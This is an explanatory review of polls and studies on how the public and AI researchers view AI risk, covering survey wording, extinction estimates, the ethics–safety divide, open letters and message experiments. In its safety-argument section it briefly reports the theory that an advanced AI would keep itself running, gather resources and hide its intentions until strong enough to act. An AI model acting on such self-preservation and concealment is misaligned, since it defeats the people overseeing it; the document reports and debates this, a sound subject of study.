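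Pollsters seldom ask whether people discuss AI with each other, so this is much harder to measure. Pew asks how often people interact with AI, and 36% said at least several times a day, but someone can do that without talking about it. Climate researchers have studied conversations about their own subject, and *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) cites a study of what predicts whether people discuss global warming with family and friends. For AI, the nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's question about how often people think about AI's long-term effects. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. Without a regular question about conversation, nobody can tell whether people are avoiding the subject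 more or less than they did a year ago.

### What people picture when a pollster says "AI"

Pew Research Center (2026) asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, but people gave many others, including images and videos (7%), search engines (3%), medical uses (1%) and driverless cars (less than 0.5%). Another 4% offered a complaint about AI instead of a technology. Two people who both say they are "concerned about AI" may therefore be worrying about quite different technologies.

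For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, researchers at the newsletter secondraven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, a standard poll question taken from Ipsos. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked each person what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had pictured a distant future unconnected with anything they used.

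That result is also a problem for Roser's title, because the question drew more positive answers than negative ones. Talker Research (2026), a commercial pollster, likewise found 40% of respondents positive about AI and 30% negative. The samples may explain some of the difference, as Roser accepted only randomly recruited ones. But the wording probably matters too, because "products and services" suggests something a customer has chosen, while "AI" in "society" suggests something that happens to people.

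People also judge AI differently depending on whom it affects. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These views can be consistent, since a teacher could use AI to save an hour on worksheets and still think it is harming her pupils.

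Even a well-run series of polls can compare attitudes to different things. In 2021, Pew prefaced its question about concern and excitement over AI with a short definition, which described computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, but it has since dropped the definition. The change of wording probably explains little of the rise in concern from 37% to 52%, because nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. But ChatGPT also changed what people thought of when they heard "AI". People who answered in 2021 could not have been thinking of a chatbot that writes essays, so the trend partly compares feelings about different technologies.

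### Awareness of existential risk

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is the best-known attempt to measure whether people connect AI with human extinction without being prompted. The Observatory, which wants the public to know more about such dangers, asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counted people as aware if they listed AI, "robots" or "computers", but "technology" did not count.

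| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory doubts that 34% means much as a single number, since some participants did not take the question seriously and some gave contradictory answers. It recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and they may well spend more time online than the average American, which could make the figure too high. But the scoring undercounts awareness, because it only counts people who rank AI among the top three threats. Somebody who has read three books on AI risk but thinks that nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are all likelier would count as unaware.

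The rise is more informative than the level, because the method stayed the same. With samples of 300, a ten-point rise since December 2025 is probably too large to be chance. The Observatory suggests it was caused by faster progress in AI and news over the summer about AI systems misbehaving. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys cannot test it.

Agreement is far more common when the pollster brings up the danger. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat. Roser concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That slightly overstates the result, since the pollster supplied the idea and "somewhat concerned" is a weak answer. Ipsos used a stricter test in October, asking people to rate several possible consequences of AI. It found that 33%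 saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking into secure computers. The 33% is close to the Observatory's 34% only by coincidence, because the Observatory's figure is the share who think of the danger unprompted.

### Why a worried majority might keep quiet

People may hesitate to bring up AI even if most of them are worried about it. Social scientists have two related explanations for this kind of silence.

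Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what the others think, usually by underestimating how many agree with them. The standard example comes from Princeton University, where the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students about their own attitude to drinking and the average student's. As *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) recounts, students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with alcohol. A student with doubts sees others drinking, hears no objections and assumes they approve. He stays silent too, and the next student draws the same conclusion from him. According to *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), when Prentice and Miller returned in December, the men had moved their own attitudes towards the drinking culture, so an opinion that few had held was becoming more common because students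 thought it already was.

The spiral of silence, a theory by the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, concerns what people say aloud. According to *Beyond Trolling* (2020), it begins when people use the media to judge which opinions are in the majority, and those who think they are outnumbered speak less because they fear isolation. Others then hear that opinion less often and assume it is even rarer, so more of the people who hold it go quiet. People can wrongly believe they are outnumbered, so pluralistic ignorance can start the spiral, and the resulting silence sustains the false belief.

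The theory's claim about fear of isolation is its least certain part. In an experiment for a thesis at Central European University, Juncosa found no significant link between this fear and willingness to share an opinion. People were more likely to speak up if they were sure of their view or thought the issue important. As the theory predicts, participants also relied heavily on their impressions when deciding whether to express a political opinion.

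The most thorough evidence that people misjudge what most others think comes from research on climate change. In the interview *Climate change actions are far more popular than people in U.S. realize*, a researcher says that about 80% of Americans support a policy for building wind and solar power, but Americans guess that only 43% do. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, cite a study across 125 countries in which 69% of people would give up some income to fight climate change but believed far fewer others would. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, with 3,653 participants in 11 countries, also found that people underestimated how many others shared their beliefs about the climate.

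People tend to underestimate large percentages and overestimate small ones whatever the subject, which could explain some of this. A guess that is too low therefore does not by itself prove that anyone has been keeping quiet, though an error as large as 37 points is harder to explain this way.

Nobody appears to have tested either idea on public opinion about AI. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* looks for pluralistic ignorance among AI agents, so it isn't evidence about people. The closest study of people is probably *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026), which found that Americans underestimate how much others care about people not yet born. Concern about extinction overlaps with concern for future generations, but many people who worry about AI are worried about their own jobs.

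A pollster could run a basic test cheaply by asking a random sample whether they worry about losing control of AI, and then what percentage of Americans they think would say yes. Researchers could find out who stays silent by adapting the questions in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), which asked members of online communities whether they agreed with an opinion, whether the community should allow it, and how likely they were to post it.

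It is hard to predict how accurately people would guess the extent of public worry about AI. The worry has had so much press coverage in 2026 that they may guess correctly or even overestimate it. They could still underestimate worry about extinction, because someone who raises it at work, unlike someone who raises jobs or data centers, risks sounding like a science fiction fan.

### First answers

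Polls also miss the views of people who answer "don't know". Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025), in *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*, analysed a 2019 survey of 27,382 people across the European Union and found that those in higher social positions were more likely to give an opinion about AI rather than say "don't know". They argue that researchers write questions in the language of experts, and that people who feel politics is not for them are less inclined to answer. Analysts often drop the "don't knows", which gives better-off people more weight than they have in the population. In one earlier study that Binst and colleagues cite, the sample shrank from 27,901 respondents to 16,672. Pew's February 2026 figures show a similar gap, with 19% of lower-income Americans unsure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those with upper incomes.

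People who do answer give a first reaction, often to a question they have never considered, and they don't have to weigh one wish against another. About 8 in 10 people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but respondents could call both important without choosing between them.

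In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The two wishes are compatible if China also slows down, but may not be otherwise. Respondents did not have to choose between them and heard no arguments about whether China would agree to slow down. Organisers of a deliberative poll can present people with both the choice and the arguments.

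## Studies of AI researchers and their publications

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the public debate about AI, so people hear little from the thousands of researchers who do the everyday work. The team, at University College London (UCL), asked researchers what they think but did not count whom journalists quote, so its claim about who dominates the debate is based on impression.

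### The one greatest worry

The UCL team identified 165,226 authors from AI papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. In June and July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey, for a published response rate of 7.6%. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 of these, or about 4% of the people invited. Men made up 81% of respondents. About 77% worked in universities or other research organisations, so researchers at AI companies were a small minority. The survey was only in English.

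One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
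| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% for existential risk as a corrective to talk of long-term dangers, but the figure depends on how the coders sorted the answers. One person wrote that human-level AI was approaching before anyone was ready for it in terms of safety, and the team put that answer under "safety". The last four rows of the table together make up at most 10% of answers, about the same share as malicious use. Not all of those answers are about extinction. The example the team prints for "alignment and control" is about people using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves their interests.

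In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, accepts that the 3% figure leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI. She was more struck by how many people worried about what users do with the technology. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, though few respondents described a specific case.

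Researchers were much more hopeful than the public. Some 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. But both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They therefore differ mostly about the benefits.

### The chance of extinction

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers for probabilities (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They emailed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, offered $50 to take part, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They gave some respondents one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

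| What is the probability that ... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Because the median was 5%, at least half of respondents gave 5% or more. The means are much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

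The second row is a reason to be cautious about quoting these figures. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances might cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be likelier than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Respondents were randomly assigned one question or the other, so nobody contradicted themselves. Wording made an even larger difference in another pair of questions. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts.

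### How both results can be true

The 3% from the UCL question is the share of researchers who worry most about extinction, while the 5% from the 2023 question is a median estimate of its probability, so their similarity is a coincidence. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried most about misinformation, the UCL result would be 0% and the 2023 result would be 5%.

A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still not rank it as a top concern. The main 2023 question set no date, people tend to worry more about what they can already see, and some respondents may have given a number because they were asked for one. It therefore doesn't follow from the 3% that the other 97% consider the risk negligible, or from the 5% that researchers spend much time thinking about it.

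*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a third kind of question and got different results. It asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk got only about twice the share expected by chance. The five-year limit also made experts less likely to pick extinction, which many people expect later or never.

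Survey results depend on who answers as well as on what they are asked. The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered an adapted version of the main 2023 question, and its median before the talk was ten times the researchers' figure. The more than two years of progress in AI between the two surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

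Neither survey came from a neutral party. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues had kept their invitation vague to avoid attracting the most worried researchers, and they found no sign of a large bias in who replied. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author of the UCL survey, had already complained in *Science* that existential worries take attention from everything else. These leanings don't make the numbers wrong, but they probably influenced which questions each team asked and which result it put first.

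Both surveys are also old for a fast-moving field. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ*, which defends the method, still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field (2025) studied this disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to behave like an agent with drives of its own.

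Of the researchers surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since a researcher can think the danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

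His evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample. Most of them came through the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and they knew the terms and worried about the risks.

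Field had a better test of his explanation that ignorance is the main obstacle. He randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. If he were right, the three warnings should have changed people's opinions more than the article did. He found no significant difference, which gives his explanation no support. But only 87 people were left by then and they read for less than five minutes, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

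### The ethics and safety communities

Researchers who worry about AI also disagree among themselves. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year at OpenAI, told an audience that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had then learned that the two communities "despise each other". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, by the mathematician Häggström (2024), describes this as an exaggeration, though less of one than one might wish.

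The AI ethics community works mainly on the harms of present systems, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, while the AI safety community works mainly on keeping increasingly capable systems under control, including to reduce existential risk. People often call these short-term and long-term concerns, but Häggström wants to drop the labels because many safety researchers expect the critical moment within years.

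*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety research to philosophers such as Bostrom and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It traces ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Journalists often describe a "schism" between the two fields, but these origins support an essay, reposted by OODA Loop, that rejects the word as ahistorical. The two groups did not split from a common body, so there may be no earlier unity to restore.

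### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics communities by looking at who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to discard papers that were about something else, which left 6,442. In a sample, the model's decisions closely matched those of two human judges.

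A paper with only safety keywords counted as safety (2,874 papers), one with only ethics keywords counted as ethics (2,959), and one with both counted as mixed (609). Authors were labelled the same way, based on all their papers combined. The keyword lists are rough. For instance, "testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, so a paper on racial bias that mentions validation in its abstract could count as mixed.

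Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, either ethics or safety. Random pairing would have kept about half of them there, so the separation is real. But the published percentages fit together exactly if this figure leaves out everyone with a mixed label. Such people were 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, which excluded authors with only one paper. The result therefore seems to mean that pure specialists in ethics and safety seldom write together.

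The study's other well-known figure is weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors appeared in 88.1% of these chains, and in 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. So nearly all of the concentration arises because a few people write with many others, whatever they write about.

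They also report that safety and ethics authors are connected less often than chance would predict. Chains of five steps or fewer joined 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. But they joined only 15.0% of pairs in which both authors worked on ethics. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher, probably because ethics researchers form a looser network in general.

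Co-authorship shows who works together, but researchers can also read, cite, argue with and influence each other without sharing a paper. A gap in co-authorship does not show hostility either, since specialists in any subject tend to write with each other. Judging whether this gap is unusual would require the same measurement for other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics. The study also leaves out journals, company reports and preprints, where much safety research appears.

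### Three open letters

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed, including Bengio. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does. These critics thought the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored the damage the industry was already doing.

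In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and more than 500 others signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it proposed no measures, and critics noted that the company heads went on building the technology. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". In an editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

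The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. The condition about public support partly addresses the concerns of the ethics community, which has long asked who gets to decide. But the statement includes no demands about present systems, so it does not settle the argument over priorities.

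Signatures do not show how many researchers disagree with a letter, because nobody can sign against it. In their 2023 survey, a few months after the first two letters, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. The pause letter's position was therefore not the majority view among AI researchers, and neither was the wish for faster progress.

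The extinction statement was probably closer to majority opinion, as 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace and colleagues defined that research broadly. For some respondents, they added work on bias and fairness to the list of examples, which made no significant difference to the answers. Most researchers apparently did not see work on bias and fairness as competing with other safety research.

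### The case each side makes

The ethics community focuses first on people AI already harms. If a company trains a hiring program on biased records, the program may reject qualified women. Researchers can measure this harm and identify who is responsible, which they cannot do for a machine that does not exist. Ethics researchers also ask whose values a system serves before they ask how to make it obey, because an employer or a government could control an AI system perfectly and still use it unjustly. Some fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and that justice for marginalised groups will always have to wait until a hypothetical catastrophe is dealt with. Bristow and colleagues add that companies can profit from stories about dangerously powerful AI, whether or not they are true.

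Häggström's argument for AI safety starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence through a slow and crude search, so engineers can presumably build something much better, and may do so soon. Unless they take great care, the machine's goals may differ from human ones, because almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence. Whatever its goal, a machine will achieve it more easily if it keeps running, acquires resources and hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act. If this is right, people who wait for clear evidence of the harm before acting will act too late.

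The step about goals is the most disputed. Häggström discusses two philosophers, Müller and Cannon, who argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. He replies that they confuse facts with values, since a machine could know what humans consider wrong and not care. He grants that the theory is not proven. Others doubt the timing. One of Field's respondents complained that forecasters assume past trends will continue.

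A person can believe both that biased hiring programs need fixing now and that a future system might escape control. In 2023, Hinton called the threat from superior machines more serious than bias and discrimination, but added that bias needed urgent attention too. Häggström accuses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of AI safety, of leaving out the second point when they quoted Hinton.

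In Häggström's reading of the literature, demands that the other side be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He says that his own work is mostly on the safety side. His observation may well be accurate, but the safety camp has less need to ask others to step back, because the heads of the largest AI companies have signed its warnings.

Both sides also question each other's motives. Gebru and Torres connect the safety community with a group of futurist movements and, through them, with eugenics. Häggström calls this "grievance archaeology", but in the same essay he offers psychological reasons why ethicists dismiss existential risk. One is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that would kill everyone alike. He labels this speculation, and it follows his complaint that ethicists rarely answer the arguments. But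 a reader from the ethics side would mainly learn that he doubts their reasons are sincere.

### Proposals for working together

Bristow and colleagues consider the division partly false, because opinions on AI vary far more than two labels suggest. They recommend five things:

- institutions that cover both sets of concerns, with different teams responsible for each
- projects that bring together people from many disciplines
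- empirical tests of disputed claims, where possible
- "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side
- ways for the public to contribute to decisions about AI products

The fourth piece of advice needs the fewest resources. Bristow and colleagues hope it will counter pluralistic ignorance, since some researchers may keep quiet about their doubts because they think no one shares them. An ethicist who says she takes loss of control seriously may discover that several colleagues do too. But saying so could harm her reputation, and the advice works only if the first few people accept that risk.

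Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, would be wary of the first recommendation. They distinguish four ways of handling the dispute: attacking the other side, refusing to engage, coexisting but working separately, and "critical bridging", in which people state their disagreements openly and cooperate where they can. Their example of working separately is giving fairness to one team and control to another. This avoids conflict, but problems that involve both teams can go unnoticed.

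To find where the two communities could cooperate, the researchers compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of which they collected from laboratories and individual researchers. One team member read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories. Both communities studied how to explain what AI systems do, make tests of AI reliable, trace training data, prevent malicious use and fill gaps in regulation. Work with members of the public was common in ethics and almost absent from safety. Only safety researchers monitored the written reasoning of AI models.

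Both communities want explanations of how AI systems reach their decisions, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want them so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. An explanation that helps an engineer find a fault inside a model may be useless to someone the model has refused a loan. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to misuse it and treats different groups fairly. Designers of such a test would at least have to decide what to do when the two requirements conflict.

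Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of safety papers became more like that of ethics papers over the years. This could be a sign of convergence, but they point out that it may partly result from researchers using AI to write, which makes everyone's prose more alike.

They themselves raise the most serious objection to bridging. They say confrontation is sometimes more useful, because a compromise may let a company look ethical or safe without changing what it does. They also set aside the values, politics and funding behind the dispute, which they say may be its main causes. If they are right, a list of shared research problems will help the people who already want to cooperate but make little difference to the rest.

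Häggström wants ethics and safety researchers to ally against the accelerationists, who think the real danger is that regulation will slow AI down. He argues that the two groups have a common opponent because both want caution. But the groups have not always divided this way. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI poses no existential threat, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

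Torres rejects the alliance, expecting safety researchers to join the accelerationists as soon as those researchers believe they can control superintelligence. Häggström finds some support for this in the companies whose heads signed the extinction statement and kept racing. Bristow and colleagues supply another objection by warning against sorting everyone who works on AI into hostile camps, including accelerationists and the cautious. An alliance might reconcile two of the camps but create a larger conflict with the accelerationists, and more than a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey said faster progress would make them more optimistic.

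## Experiments with messages and single events

Researchers can randomly assign people to read different messages to test part of the ethics community's fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

### The distraction argument

The argument has three premises:

1. People and institutions have only so much attention to give to the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of that attention.
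3. That attention would otherwise have gone to present harms, such as biased hiring programs and deepfakes.

If all three are true, present harms get less attention than they would have had.

Attention is limited, and by 2023 the risk of extinction from AI was getting some of it. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. It is unclear whether this attention was taken from present harms or added to the total. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a month on AI, all about present harms. If the editor replaces four of them with articles on extinction, only six on present harms remain. But if fear of extinction persuades her to add six articles on it, the paper still runs ten on present harms.

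In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected four ways that critics in the popular media say talk about extinction distracts from present problems. They claim it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would harm work on present problems.

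They were mostly unconvinced. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives probably owe their prominence to the power and resources they already had. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

These replies are reasonable, but they rest on examples, and the veto is a poor one. Before Newsom could veto the bill, legislators had to debate and pass it, which took time they could have spent on something else. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.)

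### A test with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 (February) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

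The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of each outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

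| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
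| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nine of the ten changes were increases, so concern about immediate harm did not generally fall as this rating rose.

The exception came in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. The article's title says without qualification that existential narratives do not distract. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which fits the results better.

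The ratings have two weaknesses as a test of the argument. First, participants rated each danger separately and could give them all the highest score, but limited attention only matters when people must choose. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Second, participants gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact. Anyone who had seriously pictured the end of humanity would presumably have scored it higher, so the impact question may not have measured what it was meant to.

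### Where the argument survives

The experiments do not test whether concern about one AI risk distracts institutions from others. A voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction at once, but time or money that a parliamentary committee or research council spends on one is not available for the other. The House of Lords was thinking of institutions when it warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

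*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction, treating the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

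Settling the institutional question would require counting committee hours, research grants and regulators' staff before and after 2023. Other topics can also take attention from catastrophic risks, as they did when the international summits widened their agenda.

### Which messages make people want to act

Talk of extinction may fail to get people involved, even if it does no damage. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about which messages would do most to get them involved, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

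Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, all three of which did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk was last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's description of it as the weakest theme across all demographics is too strong.

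A ranking like this one shows which message people prefer, but not whether any of them works. One message has to come last even if all 18 are effective. The team had no control group that read nothing, and it did not observe anyone taking action. In its focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore do more to worry people than to get them to sign petitions.

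Researchers can measure action directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot about one of eight political issues and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. Measuring action matters because people who change their opinion may not act on it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite evidence that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Without a similar experiment on warnings about AI, it is unclear whether a short message about extinction makes people more or less willing to act on the risk.

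### Why extinction might put people off

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes three psychological barriers.

People avoid thoughts of death, and according to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes them anxious, so they protect themselves by holding more tightly to what they already believe. If the theory is right, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but lead most of them to dismiss it.

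People misjudge exponential growth. If something doubles every six months, it is 1,024 times as large after five years. Someone who expects every six months to add the same amount as the first would guess 11 times. So a forecast of very rapid AI progress can feel like fantasy even to someone who accepts every step of it.

People also have no personal experience of an AI takeover. They remember information better when they can connect it with themselves, as many people can with losing a job or worrying about a child.

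The team took these psychological explanations from research on other subjects. The message test recorded only what people chose, not why, and the team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI. Its members also work for campaign and policy organisations and want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in finding a message that works.

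Some of the paper's evidence counts against the idea that avoiding thoughts of death is the main barrier. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality. When focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The paper also discusses *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public opinion. The team replies that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may explain why nuclear war felt real to them, but not why thoughts of death didn't put them off.

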